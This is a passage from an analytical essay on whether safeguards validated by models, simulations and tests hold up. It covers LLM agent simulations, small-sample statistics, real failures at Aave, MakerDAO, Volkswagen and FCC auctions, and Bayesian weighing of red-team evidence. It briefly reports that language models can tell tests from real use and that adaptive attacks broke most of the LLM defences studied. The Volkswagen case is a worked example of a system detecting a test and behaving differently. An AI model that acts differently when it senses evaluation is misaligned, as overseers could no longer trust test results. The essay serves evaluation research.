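The Llama runs also show that a stable result can be wrong for the purpose. In the 41 scenarios where the payoffs favoured the green outcome, Llama reached that outcome in 93 to 98 percent of runs without a persona, whether or not the payoffs were visible. The larger Qwen model fell from 96 to 17 percent when the payoffs became visible. Llama was steadier because it hardly reacted to the payoffs, and it kept avoiding pollution even when the payoffs favoured polluting.

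A researcher can test whether a penalty causes compliance by removing the penalty. If a language model playing the developer in the audit model still runs the safety test when the fine is zero, its compliance under a fine of 50 is not evidence that the fine works.

### Rewordings that mattered and rewordings that didn't

Not every change of wording has a large effect. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) simulated a town of 100 people facing an epidemic, with ChatGPT deciding each day whether each person stayed at home. The results did not change significantly when "knows about" the virus became "is aware of" the virus, when all the agents were given women's names, or when half were named Jose and half Maria.

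Replacing "knows" with "learns" reduced the share of agents who went out by about 10 percentage points at the same level of infection. Williams and Hosseinichimeh had expected this, since someone who is just learning of a virus may be more cautious than someone who has known about it for a while. They also tried telling the agents that they already had enough savings, expecting them to stay at home more, but the agents went out more.

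These tests used five runs per version of the text and apparently a 2023 version of ChatGPT. The statistical analysis treated each simulated day as a separate observation, although days within a run influence one another, which can make an effect look more certain than it is. Finding no significant effect in five runs is also weak evidence that there is none. The most useful result is that, under every version of the text, agents stayed at home more as infections rose, although the wording changed how cautious they were.

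Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026) found the direction of effects less stable in *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*. They gave three language models 224 profiles of people who inject drugs and asked how each person would behave in stable housing and when homeless. They then repeated the questions in different words intended to mean the same, and checked whether homelessness still had an effect in the same direction for each person and each of nine outcomes. It didn't in 7 percent of cases for DeepSeek, 17 percent for Claude and 43 percent for GPT-OSS.

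DeepSeek's consistency is weak evidence of robustness. Under the original wording, it predicted zero overdoses for all 224 people in both housing conditions, and a model that gives everyone the same answer has little opportunity to be inconsistent. Mao and colleagues also didn't test whether the reversals would change the outcome of a full simulation. Many small reversals could cancel out in a large population, unless they shifted predictions in the same direction.

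A language model's answers to factual questions are a poor guide to how it will behave in a simulation. When Mao and colleagues asked the models about 28 relationships that earlier research supports, the models gave the right direction for 82 to 93 percent of them, but the behaviour they generated matched only 46 to 68 percent. GPT-OSS, for example, correctly answered that homelessness is associated with more syringe sharing, but generated slightly less sharing among homeless people. Similarly, a model that can explain why fines deter companies may still ignore fines when it plays a company.

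### What ten runs can show

A simulation with language models usually gives a different result each time, even with the same instructions. Researchers therefore run it repeatedly and report how often the safeguard failed, but ten runs give a very imprecise estimate of this rate.

If 8 of 10 runs fail, the 95 percent interval for the true failure rate is about 44 to 97 percent. The lower end is the failure rate at which 8 or more of ten runs would fail 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 8 or fewer would fail 2.5 percent of the time. If 1 of 10 runs fails, the interval is about 0.3 to 45 percent.

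Both cases come from Vedanta and Kumaraguru's simulated governments. Their rates for GPT-5 Mini are based on 8, 10 and 12 runs, and all their other rates are based on 10 runs each. The table gives exact 95 percent intervals for some of their counts of governance failures.

| Model and form of government | Failed runs | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, socialist | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3–45% |
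| Claude, communist | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |
| Claude, federal | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| GPT-5 Mini, communist | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 47–99.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, any of the three | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |

The first and third intervals barely overlap. If the two true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about 1 comparison in 180, which is good evidence that they differ. The 40-point gap between the communist and federal templates would arise by chance in about 1 comparison in 6, so the data don't show which template is worse for Claude. The 4B model failed every time, but a true failure rate of 70 percent would also be compatible with the data.

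More runs narrow the interval. In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs without a safeguard (an interval of roughly 39 to 61 percent) and in 5 of 90 with sanctions (roughly 2 to 12 percent), so the two intervals are far apart. The intervals don't account for differences among the six pairings of models, but all six colluded less with sanctions.

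However, extra runs don't protect against a poor modelling choice. Ten thousand runs of GPT-5.2 with the bullet list would have measured its cooperation rate of about 23 percent very precisely, but they would not have shown that the same instructions in prose produce 98 percent. Once there are enough runs to see a large effect, it is usually better to use the next hundred to test a different wording or a different language model than to repeat the same setup.

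### Comparison with real behaviour

A result that holds under every change of wording can still be wrong about people. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how 35 studies validated their simulations, meaning how they checked them against the world. Many relied only on someone's judgement that the agents seemed believable. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous studies did not show operational validity, which means that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose.

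Believability is a weak test because language models are trained to produce plausible text. Comparing the output with data can reveal errors that a reader would miss. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents imitated other users' likes and dislikes, as people do, but comparison with human data showed that the agents did so more strongly. A study of misinformation that used these agents would probably exaggerate how fast a false story spreads.

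Larooij and Törnberg also warn that a language model may reproduce behaviour described in its training data instead of generating it. Thousands of texts describe how tit for tat sustains cooperation, so two language models that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma may be repeating that result. A researcher can reduce this problem by using a game with unfamiliar payoffs and no recognisable name.

The laboratory experiments on the paradox of penalties already provide some human data for safeguards based on fines. Researchers could have language models play the same games under the same penalties and see whether they respond as strongly as people did. If the simulated offenders ignored the penalty or stopped offending altogether, researchers would have a reason not to use them to choose the size of a fine.

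When the actors in the real system are also AI agents, as they would be in a market run by software, it matters whether the simulated agents use the same language models and instructions as the ones companies will deploy, not whether they resemble people. The format of a persona can change cooperation by 75 points, so a regulator can learn little from a test on one set of instructions about agents whose owners write their own.

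### Which changes are fair tests?

A defender of a result may object that a failed sensitivity test proves nothing, because any model can be broken by changing it enough. Ye and colleagues consider a version of this objection and agree that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices, but they reply that other fields have routines for dealing with this, such as reanalysing the same data in every defensible way. Simulations with language models need their own routines.

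Whether a change to the model counts against a result depends on exactly what is claimed. For example, the claim might be that inspecting with probability 0.3 and fining 50 deters every developer who gains at most 10 by skipping a test and can only test or skip, provided that inspectors detect at least 70 percent of skipped tests.

| Change to the audit model | What should happen if the claim is true | If it doesn't happen |
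|---|---|---|
| Developers decide one after another, not all at once | They still run the test | The result depended on timing that the claim never mentioned |
| A language model plays the developer, and its instructions change from prose to a list | It still runs the test | The result depended on the format |
| The detection rate falls to 0.7 | Developers still run the test | The claim is false as stated |
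| The fine falls to zero | Developers skip the test | Something other than the fine explains their compliance |
| The gain rises to 25 | The claim makes no prediction | There is nothing to refute |

Only the last change is unfair, and only because it goes beyond the limit stated in the claim. If the claim were simply that the audit deters developers, a gain of 25 would be a fair test, and the audit would fail it. Huberman and Glance's change was likewise fair, because Nowak and May had drawn conclusions about cooperation in nature, where animals and cells don't all change strategy at the same instant.

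A change of wording is a fair test only if the meaning stays the same, and the researcher isn't the best judge of that. "Knows" and "learns" differ in meaning, so the epidemic model's response to that change isn't a fault. To check a rewording, the researcher can show both versions to several people who don't know the results and ask whether they would act differently on the two versions. The researcher should also try several rewordings, because a single one may happen to be harmless, as "is aware of" was.

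The test should also cover the quantity that the claim is about. For a safeguard, this is usually a difference, such as how much less firms collude with sanctions than without them. Suppose a new persona format lowered severe collusion from 50 to 20 percent without sanctions and from 5.6 to 2 percent with them. Both rates would fall by more than half, but sanctions would still prevent about nine tenths of severe collusion. The researcher has to rerun the simulation with and without sanctions to find this out. A researcher who reran only the version with sanctions would see a lower rate and might credit the sanctions with an improvement that came from the format.

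Differences between conditions are often more stable across modelling choices than absolute levels, though not always. In the epidemic model, changing the wording made agents more or less cautious, but they always stayed at home more when infections rose. In the study by Mao and colleagues, the difference between being housed and being homeless changed direction in up to 43 percent of cases.

No study can test every possible change, so Ye and colleagues recommend starting with the choices most closely connected to the mechanism, trying a wide range of alternatives for each, and using several families of language model before drawing conclusions about language models in general. For a safeguard based on penalties, the first choices to test would be the wording of the agents' goals and the wording of the penalties for cheating. If the safeguard's effect disappears when either is rewritten as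 a bullet list, there is little point in testing other choices until someone has found out why.

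## What happened when modelled safeguards were put to use?

In the five cases below, the safeguards mostly worked under the conditions their models or tests had covered. Problems came from things the modellers had left out, such as a trader willing to lose money, an auction without competing bidders, and a car with software that detected when it was on a test bench. Not every case was a failure. The US spectrum auctions worked well apart from a loophole that the regulator later closed, and nobody knows how many attacks the random patrols at Los Angeles airport have prevented.

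### A trader who would risk a loss

Aave is a platform for borrowing cryptocurrency without a bank. A borrower deposits collateral worth more than the loan. If the debt rises above a set share of the collateral's value, called the liquidation threshold, outsiders called liquidators may repay part of the loan and take collateral worth slightly more than they repaid. Holders of Aave's token vote on the threshold and other settings, and the risk firm Gauntlet used simulations to advise them.

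In April 2021, Gauntlet (2021) published the results of almost 6,000 runs of an agent-based model of Aave and called the platform "resilient". Debts not covered by collateral stayed below 1 percent of all collateral, and below 5 percent for every asset. Prices in the model followed random paths, with swings fitted to past data that included the March 2020 crash. Congestion could delay liquidators, and their sales could push prices down further. The published summary lists falling collateral prices, thin markets, cascades of liquidations and losses to Aave's insurance fund as sources of market risk, but not traders who move prices on purpose.

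Such traders were publicly known by October 2022, when Avraham Eisenberg acknowledged taking part in a trade that had drained more than $100 million from another platform, Mango Markets. According to The Defiant's *Mango Markets Exploiter Says Aave Could Be Vulnerable To A Similar Attack*, Eisenberg also publicly described how someone with $100 million could exploit Aave by driving up the price of a token called REN. Gauntlet's *[ARC] Price Manipulation Implications on Aave* (2022) judged a Mango-style attack "much less likely" on Aave because its collateral traded in deeper markets, but still proposed restricting some thinly traded tokens. In the same discussion, another risk firm, Chaos Labs, warned that an attacker with $100 million or more could target several of Aave's markets.

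The trade that hurt Aave used a different token and bet on its price falling. On 13 November, an account deposited about $39 million in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. It then borrowed CRV, the token of the exchange Curve, and sold it. *Short Squeeze in DeFi Lending Market* (Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer, 2023) attributes the account to Eisenberg. If the price of CRV fell far enough, the account could buy the tokens back cheaply and repay the loan. By 22 November, it had borrowed nearly all the CRV that Aave had to lend, estimated at between about 72 million and 92 million tokens.

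CRV's price fell from $0.61 to $0.41, then rose by about 75 percent within hours. The first liquidation came at 13:31 on 22 November, according to *Q4-2022 Risk-Off Measures*. Blockworks' *Feature or Flaw?* reports that liquidators needed 385 transactions over 50 minutes because so little CRV was for sale. After they had taken all the collateral, about 2.65 million CRV of debt remained. The trader lost about $10 million. Eisenberg told Blockworks, "I do not view this as an attack on either side", and declined to discuss any role in the trades.

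llamaxyz and Gauntlet (2022), in *[ARC] Repay excess debt in CRV market for Aave V2 ETH*, put the bad debt at about $1.6 million and replied that this was "well within the bounds of projected VaR". VaR, or value at risk, is a level that the model predicts losses will exceed only rarely. Gauntlet's *[ARC] Market Downturn* (2022) had estimated VaR at $8.61 million on 10 November. The loss also met the 2021 standard. It was less than 1 percent of all collateral on Aave, since the trader and one large CRV depositor together had more than $160 million there.

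The reply is right about the amount, but it doesn't show that the model had predicted the danger. The account hadn't borrowed any CRV by 10 November, so the simulation could not have included its position. The estimate also depended heavily on who had borrowed what. One user's loans of $70 million had just raised the estimate to $37.5 million, and it fell after the user repaid most of them. A single loss below the limit is also weak evidence that the estimate was right, because even if losses had a 30 percent chance of exceeding the limit, they would stay below it 70 percent of the time.

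Gauntlet's simulations seem to have performed better on the kind of shock they were built for. When the FTX exchange collapsed earlier that November, liquidators sold about $28.6 million of collateral on Aave and left no large unpaid debts. The robustness claim failed in its assumption about what kind of adversary to expect. Pauljlei (2022), in *[ARC] Risk Parameter Recommendations for Aave V2 ETH (2022-11-22)*, wrote for Gauntlet that traders had proved willing to risk a lot of their own money on trades that might not pay, and that this should change the security threshold. The equivalent in the audit model is a developer who skips the test even though the expected fine exceeds the gain.

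In *Toxic Liquidation Spirals*, Warmuz, Chaudhary and Pinna (2022) blame Aave's rules instead. A liquidator who repaid 1 unit of this debt received collateral worth 1.045 units. Suppose a borrower has collateral worth 100 and a debt of 90. If a liquidator repays 10, the debt falls to 80 and the collateral to 89.55, which lowers the ratio of debt to collateral from 90 to 89.3 percent. But if the debt starts at 97, the same repayment raises the ratio from 97 to 97.2 percent. Liquidating all the collateral would then repay only 100/1.045 = 95.7 units, leaving 1.3 unpaid even though the collateral was initially worth more than the debt.

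Warmuz and colleagues simulated a rule that halts liquidations beyond that point. The rule lowered the average loss over the next 24 hours to about $500,000, but when losses occurred, they averaged $1.4 million instead of $820,000. Two of the three researchers list 0vix, another lending platform, as their affiliation. Their evidence also came after the loss. Chaudhary and Pinna (2022) first posted their simulation of lending platforms, *A multi-asset, agent-based approach applied to DeFi lending protocol modelling*, on 16 November, six days before the loss. Their abstract, revised that December, still describes the risk under stress as small and the collateral as always sufficient.

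The settings mattered too. Over the previous year, Aave had raised the liquidation threshold for USDC from 85 to 89 percent. At 89 percent, a further 7.5 percent rise in the price of CRV was enough to take a loan from the threshold to the 95.7 percent mark, compared with 12.6 percent at the old setting. Pauljlei replied that only a threshold far below 85 percent would have helped much, and that the basic mistake was to let one user borrow so much of a token's supply. The next version of Aave allowed caps on borrowing. Heimbach and colleagues add that changing a setting required a vote lasting several days, whereas most of the selling happened in one day.

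### Auctions without competing bidders

MakerDAO manages Dai, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar. Users borrow newly created Dai by locking up collateral worth more than the loan, mostly ether at the time, in a "vault". If the collateral loses too much value, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) auctions it for Dai to repay the loan.

MakerDAO's developers had gone further than simulation. Their *MCD Bug Bounty Announcement and Security Roadmap Update* (July 2019) reported that formal verification of the core system and the auction contracts was largely complete. The specifications, in DappHub's *k-dss*, state when each contract function must succeed, when it must fail and how it changes the stored balances. For example, a function that cancels debt must subtract the same amount from four balances, and must fail if the caller lacks permission. A proving program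 then checks every path the compiled code can take against these specifications.

MakerDAO acknowledged that verification could not detect errors in the logic of the design and could only check one transaction at a time. An auction takes several transactions by different people, so the proofs didn't cover whether anyone would bid. The design relied on "keepers" to do so. These were traders who used bots to bid for collateral they hoped to resell at a profit.

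On 12 March 2020, as markets fell worldwide, ether lost more than 40 percent of its value. So many people tried to trade that the Ethereum network became congested and its fees rose sharply. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts four active keepers. One, run by the Maker Foundation, couldn't bid for hours because of technical problems, and another ran out of Dai. The other two often won with bids of almost nothing.

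Suppose a vault held ether worth $120 against a debt of 100 Dai. In a competitive auction, a keeper would pay about 100 Dai for most of the ether, and the vault's owner would get the rest back. A keeper that won with a bid of zero got all the ether for nothing, which left MakerDAO short of 100 Dai and the owner without the remaining $20.

The crash triggered 4,447 auctions and left MakerDAO about 5.4 million Dai short. It covered the gap by issuing and selling new governance tokens, which diluted the holdings of the people who governed the system. According to ForkLog, the data firm Blocknative analysed 3,994 of the auctions and found that bids of zero won 1,462 of them, or 37 percent, and that vault owners lost collateral worth $8.32 million.

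None of these accounts describes a fault in the verified functions. The contracts sold the collateral to the highest bidder, as designed, but the highest bid was close to zero. As with the proofs about Wi-Fi encryption, the proved properties could all hold while users lost money. The failure was in the environment, since the design depended on a working market and a usable network, and the developers' verification covered neither.

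If somebody caused the congestion, the modelled class of adversaries was also too narrow. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) states that attackers flooded the network with worthless transactions and then placed the zero bids. MakerDAO found insufficient evidence to confirm or rule out an attack. Blocknative's analysts reported an apparent rehearsal four days before the crash, but no evidence that hackers had caused it. A bidder could also have profited from the congestion without causing it.

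*(In)Stability for the Blockchain*, first released in June 2019, had come closer to identifying the danger. It used a separate economic model to analyse how borrowers who rush to repay their loans can push up the price of Dai, making repayment harder for everyone else. During the crash, borrowers paid about 10 percent above the usual price for Dai. The model and the proofs covered different parts of the same system, so someone who read only the proofs would have had no warning of this spiral.

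MakerDAO first responded by lengthening the auctions to six hours, which gave other keepers time to outbid a low offer. It later replaced these auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. *StableSims* (2022), which uses an agent-based model to choose incentives for the new design, explains that keepers in the old auctions needed a lot of Dai and had to lock it up while they waited. In the new auctions, a keeper can borrow the money, buy the collateral, resell it and repay the loan in one transaction. The keeper no longer needs capital but still has to get that transaction through the network.

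### Cars that recognised the test

Vehicle emissions tests have the same structure as the toy models described so far, although they use a real car. The test stands in for ordinary driving, and if a car passes, the regulator infers that it will stay within the limit on the road. The car is held in place with its wheels on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles an hour.

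Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the emissions test. Relying on that result meant assuming that a car behaves on the road as it does on the rollers, and that the manufacturer wouldn't exploit the test schedule, which was public. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, notes that the schedule was published so that independent laboratories could run the test fairly and openly.

Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the US government's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers had a reason to weaken the controls, because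 full controls could reduce performance and wear out parts. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint alleging that one filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000.

Regulators correctly measured the cars as clean during the test, but the result did not hold in other driving conditions because the manufacturer knew exactly which conditions the test covered. Repeating the same test more often would not have helped. In the audit model, the equivalent is a developer who can switch to a safe system whenever an inspector arrives. The detection rate is then zero, so even if inspection is certain and the fine is 50, the expected fine is 1 × 0 × 50 = 0.

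The first strong evidence came from testing cars outside the laboratory. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, a 2014 analysis by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation raised questions about emissions in normal use. This led regulators to the software, and they issued the violation notice on 18 September 2015. The British, German and French governments then tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. This doesn't mean 90 percent had cheating software, since a car tuned closely to the test can also emit more on the road.

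Contag and colleagues wrote a program to check engine-control software for Volkswagen's method of cheating on emissions tests. It found possible cheating code in 406 of 926 software versions, spanning eight years. They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which relied on a timer. A regulator who can inspect the software can find cheating without having to observe it while the car is running, but this program looked for a known method, and a manufacturer could write a new one.

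AI models can often recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models judged transcripts, and each distinguished tests from real use much better than chance. The study didn't measure whether models act on this ability.

### Messages hidden in bids

In 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio spectrum licences. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee had proposed selling many licences at once over many rounds. Bidders see the highest offers after each round, and the auction stays open for every licence until nobody raises a bid on any of them. A company that finds one city too expensive can therefore switch to another. An activity rule requires companies to keep bidding to stay eligible, so they can't wait and watch.

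The designers had theoretical reasons to expect sensible prices. As Milgrom later explained in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (2000), the auction ends close to competitive prices if bidders regard the licences as substitutes and, in each round, bid for whichever licences they most want at current prices. Charles Plott and others at Caltech also tested auction rules in the laboratory with people who bid for real money.

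The theoretical result assumes that a bid is only an offer to buy. The designers knew this assumption might not hold. John McMillan, who advised the FCC, explained in *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994) that open bidding is more vulnerable to collusion than sealed bidding. The FCC accepted the risk because bidders who can see one another's offers learn more about what a licence is worth.

The first auction, in July 1994, raised about $617 million, and similar licences sold for similar prices, as the theory predicted. But an auction of 1,479 smaller licences in 1996 and 1997 showed that bidders could also use their bids to send messages to rivals. The telephone companies US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West then offered $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest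 bidder and US West had shown no interest.

US West used the last three digits of its bids to warn McLeod that if it kept competing in Rochester, it would have to pay more for its Iowa licences. McLeod gave up Rochester and raised its bids in Iowa. As Paul Klemperer points out in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), the threat cost US West nothing, because McLeod outbid it for both Iowa licences.

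Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz studied the whole auction in *Collusive Bidding* (2000). They found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used such codes or retaliated against rivals, but these bidders won more than 40 percent of the spectrum on offer and paid significantly less for it. Signalling may not have caused the whole discount, since the companies that signalled may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

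The adversary class had again omitted a move, sending messages through the digits of a bid. The FCC could easily block it because it controlled the format of bids. It made bidders choose from a list of amounts, which left them no free digits. A company could still retaliate by bidding on a rival's licence, and in some later auctions the FCC also concealed who had made each bid. The basic design survived, and many other countries adopted versions of it.

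This failure came to light sooner than Volkswagen's because every bid was public, so the regulator and outside economists could read the codes that bidders meant for their rivals. Hiding bidders' identities from one another makes threats harder to direct at a particular rival, but if the FCC had also withheld its records from researchers, such threats would have been harder to find.

### Random patrols and real attackers

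Police at Los Angeles International Airport can't guard every terminal all the time. An attacker can wait for a gap in a regular schedule, and police who try to improvise tend to fall into patterns. In 2007, the airport began using ARMOR, a program that chooses random times and places for road checkpoints and dog patrols. James Pita and colleagues describe it in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008).

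The program solves a Stackelberg security game. The police choose the probability of guarding each place, and an attacker who has watched long enough to learn these probabilities picks the best target. Suppose there is one patrol and two terminals. A successful attack is worth 8 to the attacker at terminal A and 4 at terminal B, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing.

| How the patrol chooses | Attacker's expected gain at A | Attacker's expected gain at B |
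|---|---|---|
| Always guards A | 0 | 4 |
| Guards each half the time | 4 | 2 |
| Guards A two thirds of the time | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The last rule is best for the police if their losses equal the attacker's gains. Guarding A more often would make B more attractive, and guarding A less often would make A more attractive. The police need to keep the outcome of each day's draw secret, but not the probabilities.

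This calculation depends on values that the police have to estimate. If the attacker actually values B at 10 instead of 4, an attack there is worth 10 × 2/3 = 6.67. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker with different values, but someone still has to specify them. ARMOR also assumes that attackers choose the best target, given what they have seen.

Whether ARMOR prevents terrorism is almost impossible to measure. Researchers can compare its schedules with simpler ones inside the model and check that patrols have become harder to predict, but neither shows how real terrorists respond. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence. If the airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average without ARMOR, it would still have a 78 percent chance of getting through any five years without one. So nothing at the airport has visibly contradicted any part of the claim, but the claim has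 hardly been tested there.

Poaching provides much better data because it is common and leaves traces. Researchers from the same group adapted security games to wildlife parks in a program called PAWS, which suggests routes for rangers. Its first field trial showed that the program, which had divided a forest into squares and planned routes across them, took too little account of the hills. Fei Fang and colleagues rebuilt it around the ridges, streams and other routes that people and animals use (*Deploying PAWS*, 2016).

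Researchers also changed the model of the attacker, because poachers don't know the exact probability of meeting a patrol and don't always choose the most profitable place. The new attacker is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. In a simple version, the chance of choosing a target is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its expected gain. If there are two sites with expected gains of 3 and 2, a perfect attacker always chooses the first, but this one chooses it 73 percent of the time.

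Researchers then tested such formulas against years of ranger records of poaching in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Debarun Kar and colleagues found in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017) that a method based on decision trees, which sort places by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted attacks better than the earlier behavioural models. In a month-long trial, rangers went to two seldom-patrolled places that the method had flagged, where they found snares and a poached elephant.

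A trial of two flagged places can't show that the other places were safer. *Taking It for a Test Drive* (2017), by Shahrzad Gholami, Benjamin Ford and colleagues, describes a better test, in which rangers also patrolled areas that a newer model had rated as low risk. They found far more signs of poaching per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas than in the low-risk ones. This supports the model's predictions about where poachers go, but it doesn't show that patrols reduce poaching overall, because poachers might move elsewhere and rangers miss many snares.

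In the wildlife case, some of the original assumptions about attackers therefore proved wrong. Poachers were less informed and less consistent than the model assumed. A patrol plan designed for a perfect attacker can waste effort on places that such poachers rarely visit. Planning around past poaching can also fail, because poachers who learn where the patrols now go can change their habits.

### Comparing the five cases

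The table uses the parts of a robustness claim set out at the beginning. A case can involve more than one part, and the last column gives the part that most limited the claim.

| Case | Verdict beforehand | Main assumption | What happened | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | Simulations: losses stay small in volatile markets | Prices move at random, and nobody attacks at a loss | A trader's failed bet left about $1.6 million of bad debt | Adversary class; the stated limit on losses held |
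| MakerDAO | Proofs: contract functions behave as specified | Keepers can reach the auctions and compete | Zero bids won over a third of the auctions analysed | Environment |
| Emissions tests | Tests: cars meet the limit | Cars behave the same way on the road | Some emitted up to 40 times the limit | Environment, which the manufacturer exploited |
| Spectrum auctions | Theory and laboratory trials: prices are close to competitive | Bids are only offers to buy | Some bidders sent threats in the digits | Adversary class; the FCC removed the move |
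| Security games | Theory: random patrols limit the attacker's best gain | Attackers learn the probabilities and choose the best target | Unknown at the airport; poachers behaved differently | Adversary class and terrain in the wildlife case |

The cases differ most in whether anyone could remove the cause of the problem afterwards. The FCC controlled the bidding form and could remove the free digits. Aave could cap loans, but only by accepting less business. MakerDAO could make bidding easier but could not control the network. A regulator can make a car test less predictable, as the European Union has since done by adding road tests, but the manufacturer still writes the software.

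Better models alone would not always have been enough. Eisenberg had described one attack on Aave weeks before the loss, McMillan had discussed collusion before the spectrum auctions, and MakerDAO had published the limits of its proofs. In each case, people knew of the general danger but had not settled how likely it was or what would be worth giving up to remove it. By contrast, researchers found the weakness to adversarial Go strategies only by searching for it.

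### Why the cases give no failure rate

Three of the five cases involve a serious or costly failure, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often modelled safeguards fail. These cases are in the table because somebody documented both the model and what followed, and safeguards that work for years without incident rarely get a detailed investigation.

Suppose researchers model 1,000 safeguards and 20 of them fail in use. If half the failures and 1 percent of the successes become well known, a reader hears of about 10 of each. If 200 fail instead, and 5 percent of the failures and 1.25 percent of the successes become well known, the reader again hears of 10 of each. The failure rate is 2 percent in the first example and 20 percent in the second, and the reader can't tell from the well-known cases which is closer to the truth.

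The bias can also make safeguards look better than they are. Volkswagen's software stayed hidden for years even though regulators tested the cars, and similar failures may still be undiscovered. Systems with public records are also easier to study. Anyone can trace loans on Aave or bids in a spectrum auction, whereas a company that evades a confidential audit may leave nothing for outsiders to examine. The sample therefore over-represents failures that are dramatic or easy to see.

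To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to list every safeguard of a given kind that had a published model on a set date, define failure in advance and follow all of them for the same period. For lending platforms, they could list each token users may borrow, record the simulated limit on losses and count how often losses exceeded it over the next year. That rate would apply only to similar platforms facing similar traders, and it could rise once attackers learned from the first successful attack. The Ugandan field test was similar on a small scale, because rangers went to low-risk areas as well as those where the model predicted poaching.

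## How much should one study change a judgement?

A study should change a judgement about a safeguard only to the extent that its result is more likely if the safeguard resists adversaries than if it doesn't. A pass against weak attackers provides little evidence, because most bad safeguards would pass too. In the example below, such a pass raises the probability that a safeguard is sound from 20 to 23 percent, whereas a pass against strong attackers raises it to 54 percent.

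### From 20 percent to 23 or 54

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a mechanism is resistant, meaning that it keeps harm below a stated level against a stated class of adversaries. Researchers test it in a simulation. A resistant mechanism passes 95 percent of the time and fails only because of faults in the simulation, such as a bug that lets developers foresee inspections. A mechanism that isn't resistant passes 80 percent of the time against weak attackers and 20 percent against strong ones.

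If 200 of 1,000 such mechanisms are resistant, 190 of them pass against weak attackers, but so do 640 of the other 800. Only 23 percent of the 830 that pass are therefore resistant. Against strong attackers, 190 of the resistant mechanisms still pass, but only 160 of the others do, so 54 percent of the 350 that pass are resistant.

| Attackers | A non-resistant mechanism passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
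|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% of the time | 23% | 6% |
| Strong | 20% of the time | 54% | 1.5% |

The general rule is

odds after the study = odds before × *P*(result | resistant) / *P*(result | not resistant).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. For a pass against strong attackers it is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 4.75 to 4. For a pass against weak attackers it is just under 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the study provided no evidence.

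All these inputs are illustrative, but researchers could estimate some of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends using a positive control, a model known to have a dangerous capability, to measure how often testers bring it out. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the rate. For a simulated audit, researchers could weaken the audit in 20 known ways and count how many the attackers exploit. If the attackers miss 4, the estimated chance that a bad audit passes is 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 44 percent. A pass would then raise the regulator's belief to between about 35 and 80 percent. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make a pass seem like stronger evidence than it is.

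The starting figure of 20 percent is harder to justify, since nobody has a reliable failure rate for modelled safeguards. Adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 language-model defences described earlier, so the starting figure for a new defence of the same type should be low. If it is 5 percent, even passing a test against strong attackers raises it only to 20 percent. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) similarly argues that, in science generally, a statistically significant result is still more likely to be a false alarm than a real effect if enough of the claims researchers test are false.

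We learn little from a simulation whose attackers are so strong that they also defeat sound safeguards. Suppose the attackers have powers that no real attacker has, so that resistant mechanisms pass only 15 percent of the time and others 10 percent. If we were 20 percent confident that a mechanism was resistant, a pass raises our confidence to 27 percent, and a failure lowers it only to 19. Kaur therefore objects to judging red teams (people who attack a system to test it) by how often they succeed.

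How much a failure counts depends on the claim. One successful attack refutes the claim that no attack works, but a single failure can support the claim that the failure rate is low. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers to 1 percent of test prompts with one that does so for 0.5 percent. In 520 independent prompts, the safer model has a 19 percent chance of giving exactly one harmful answer. The worse model has a 2.8 percent chance, since it would typically give about five. A single harmful answer is therefore evidence for the lower rate. No harmful answers would be stronger evidence, because that result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. But if the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, so it hardly helps distinguish them.

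### Two studies with the same blind spot

If the mechanism also passes a second, independent study with strong attackers, the regulator's belief rises from 54 to 85 percent. It rises much less if both studies leave out the same attack.

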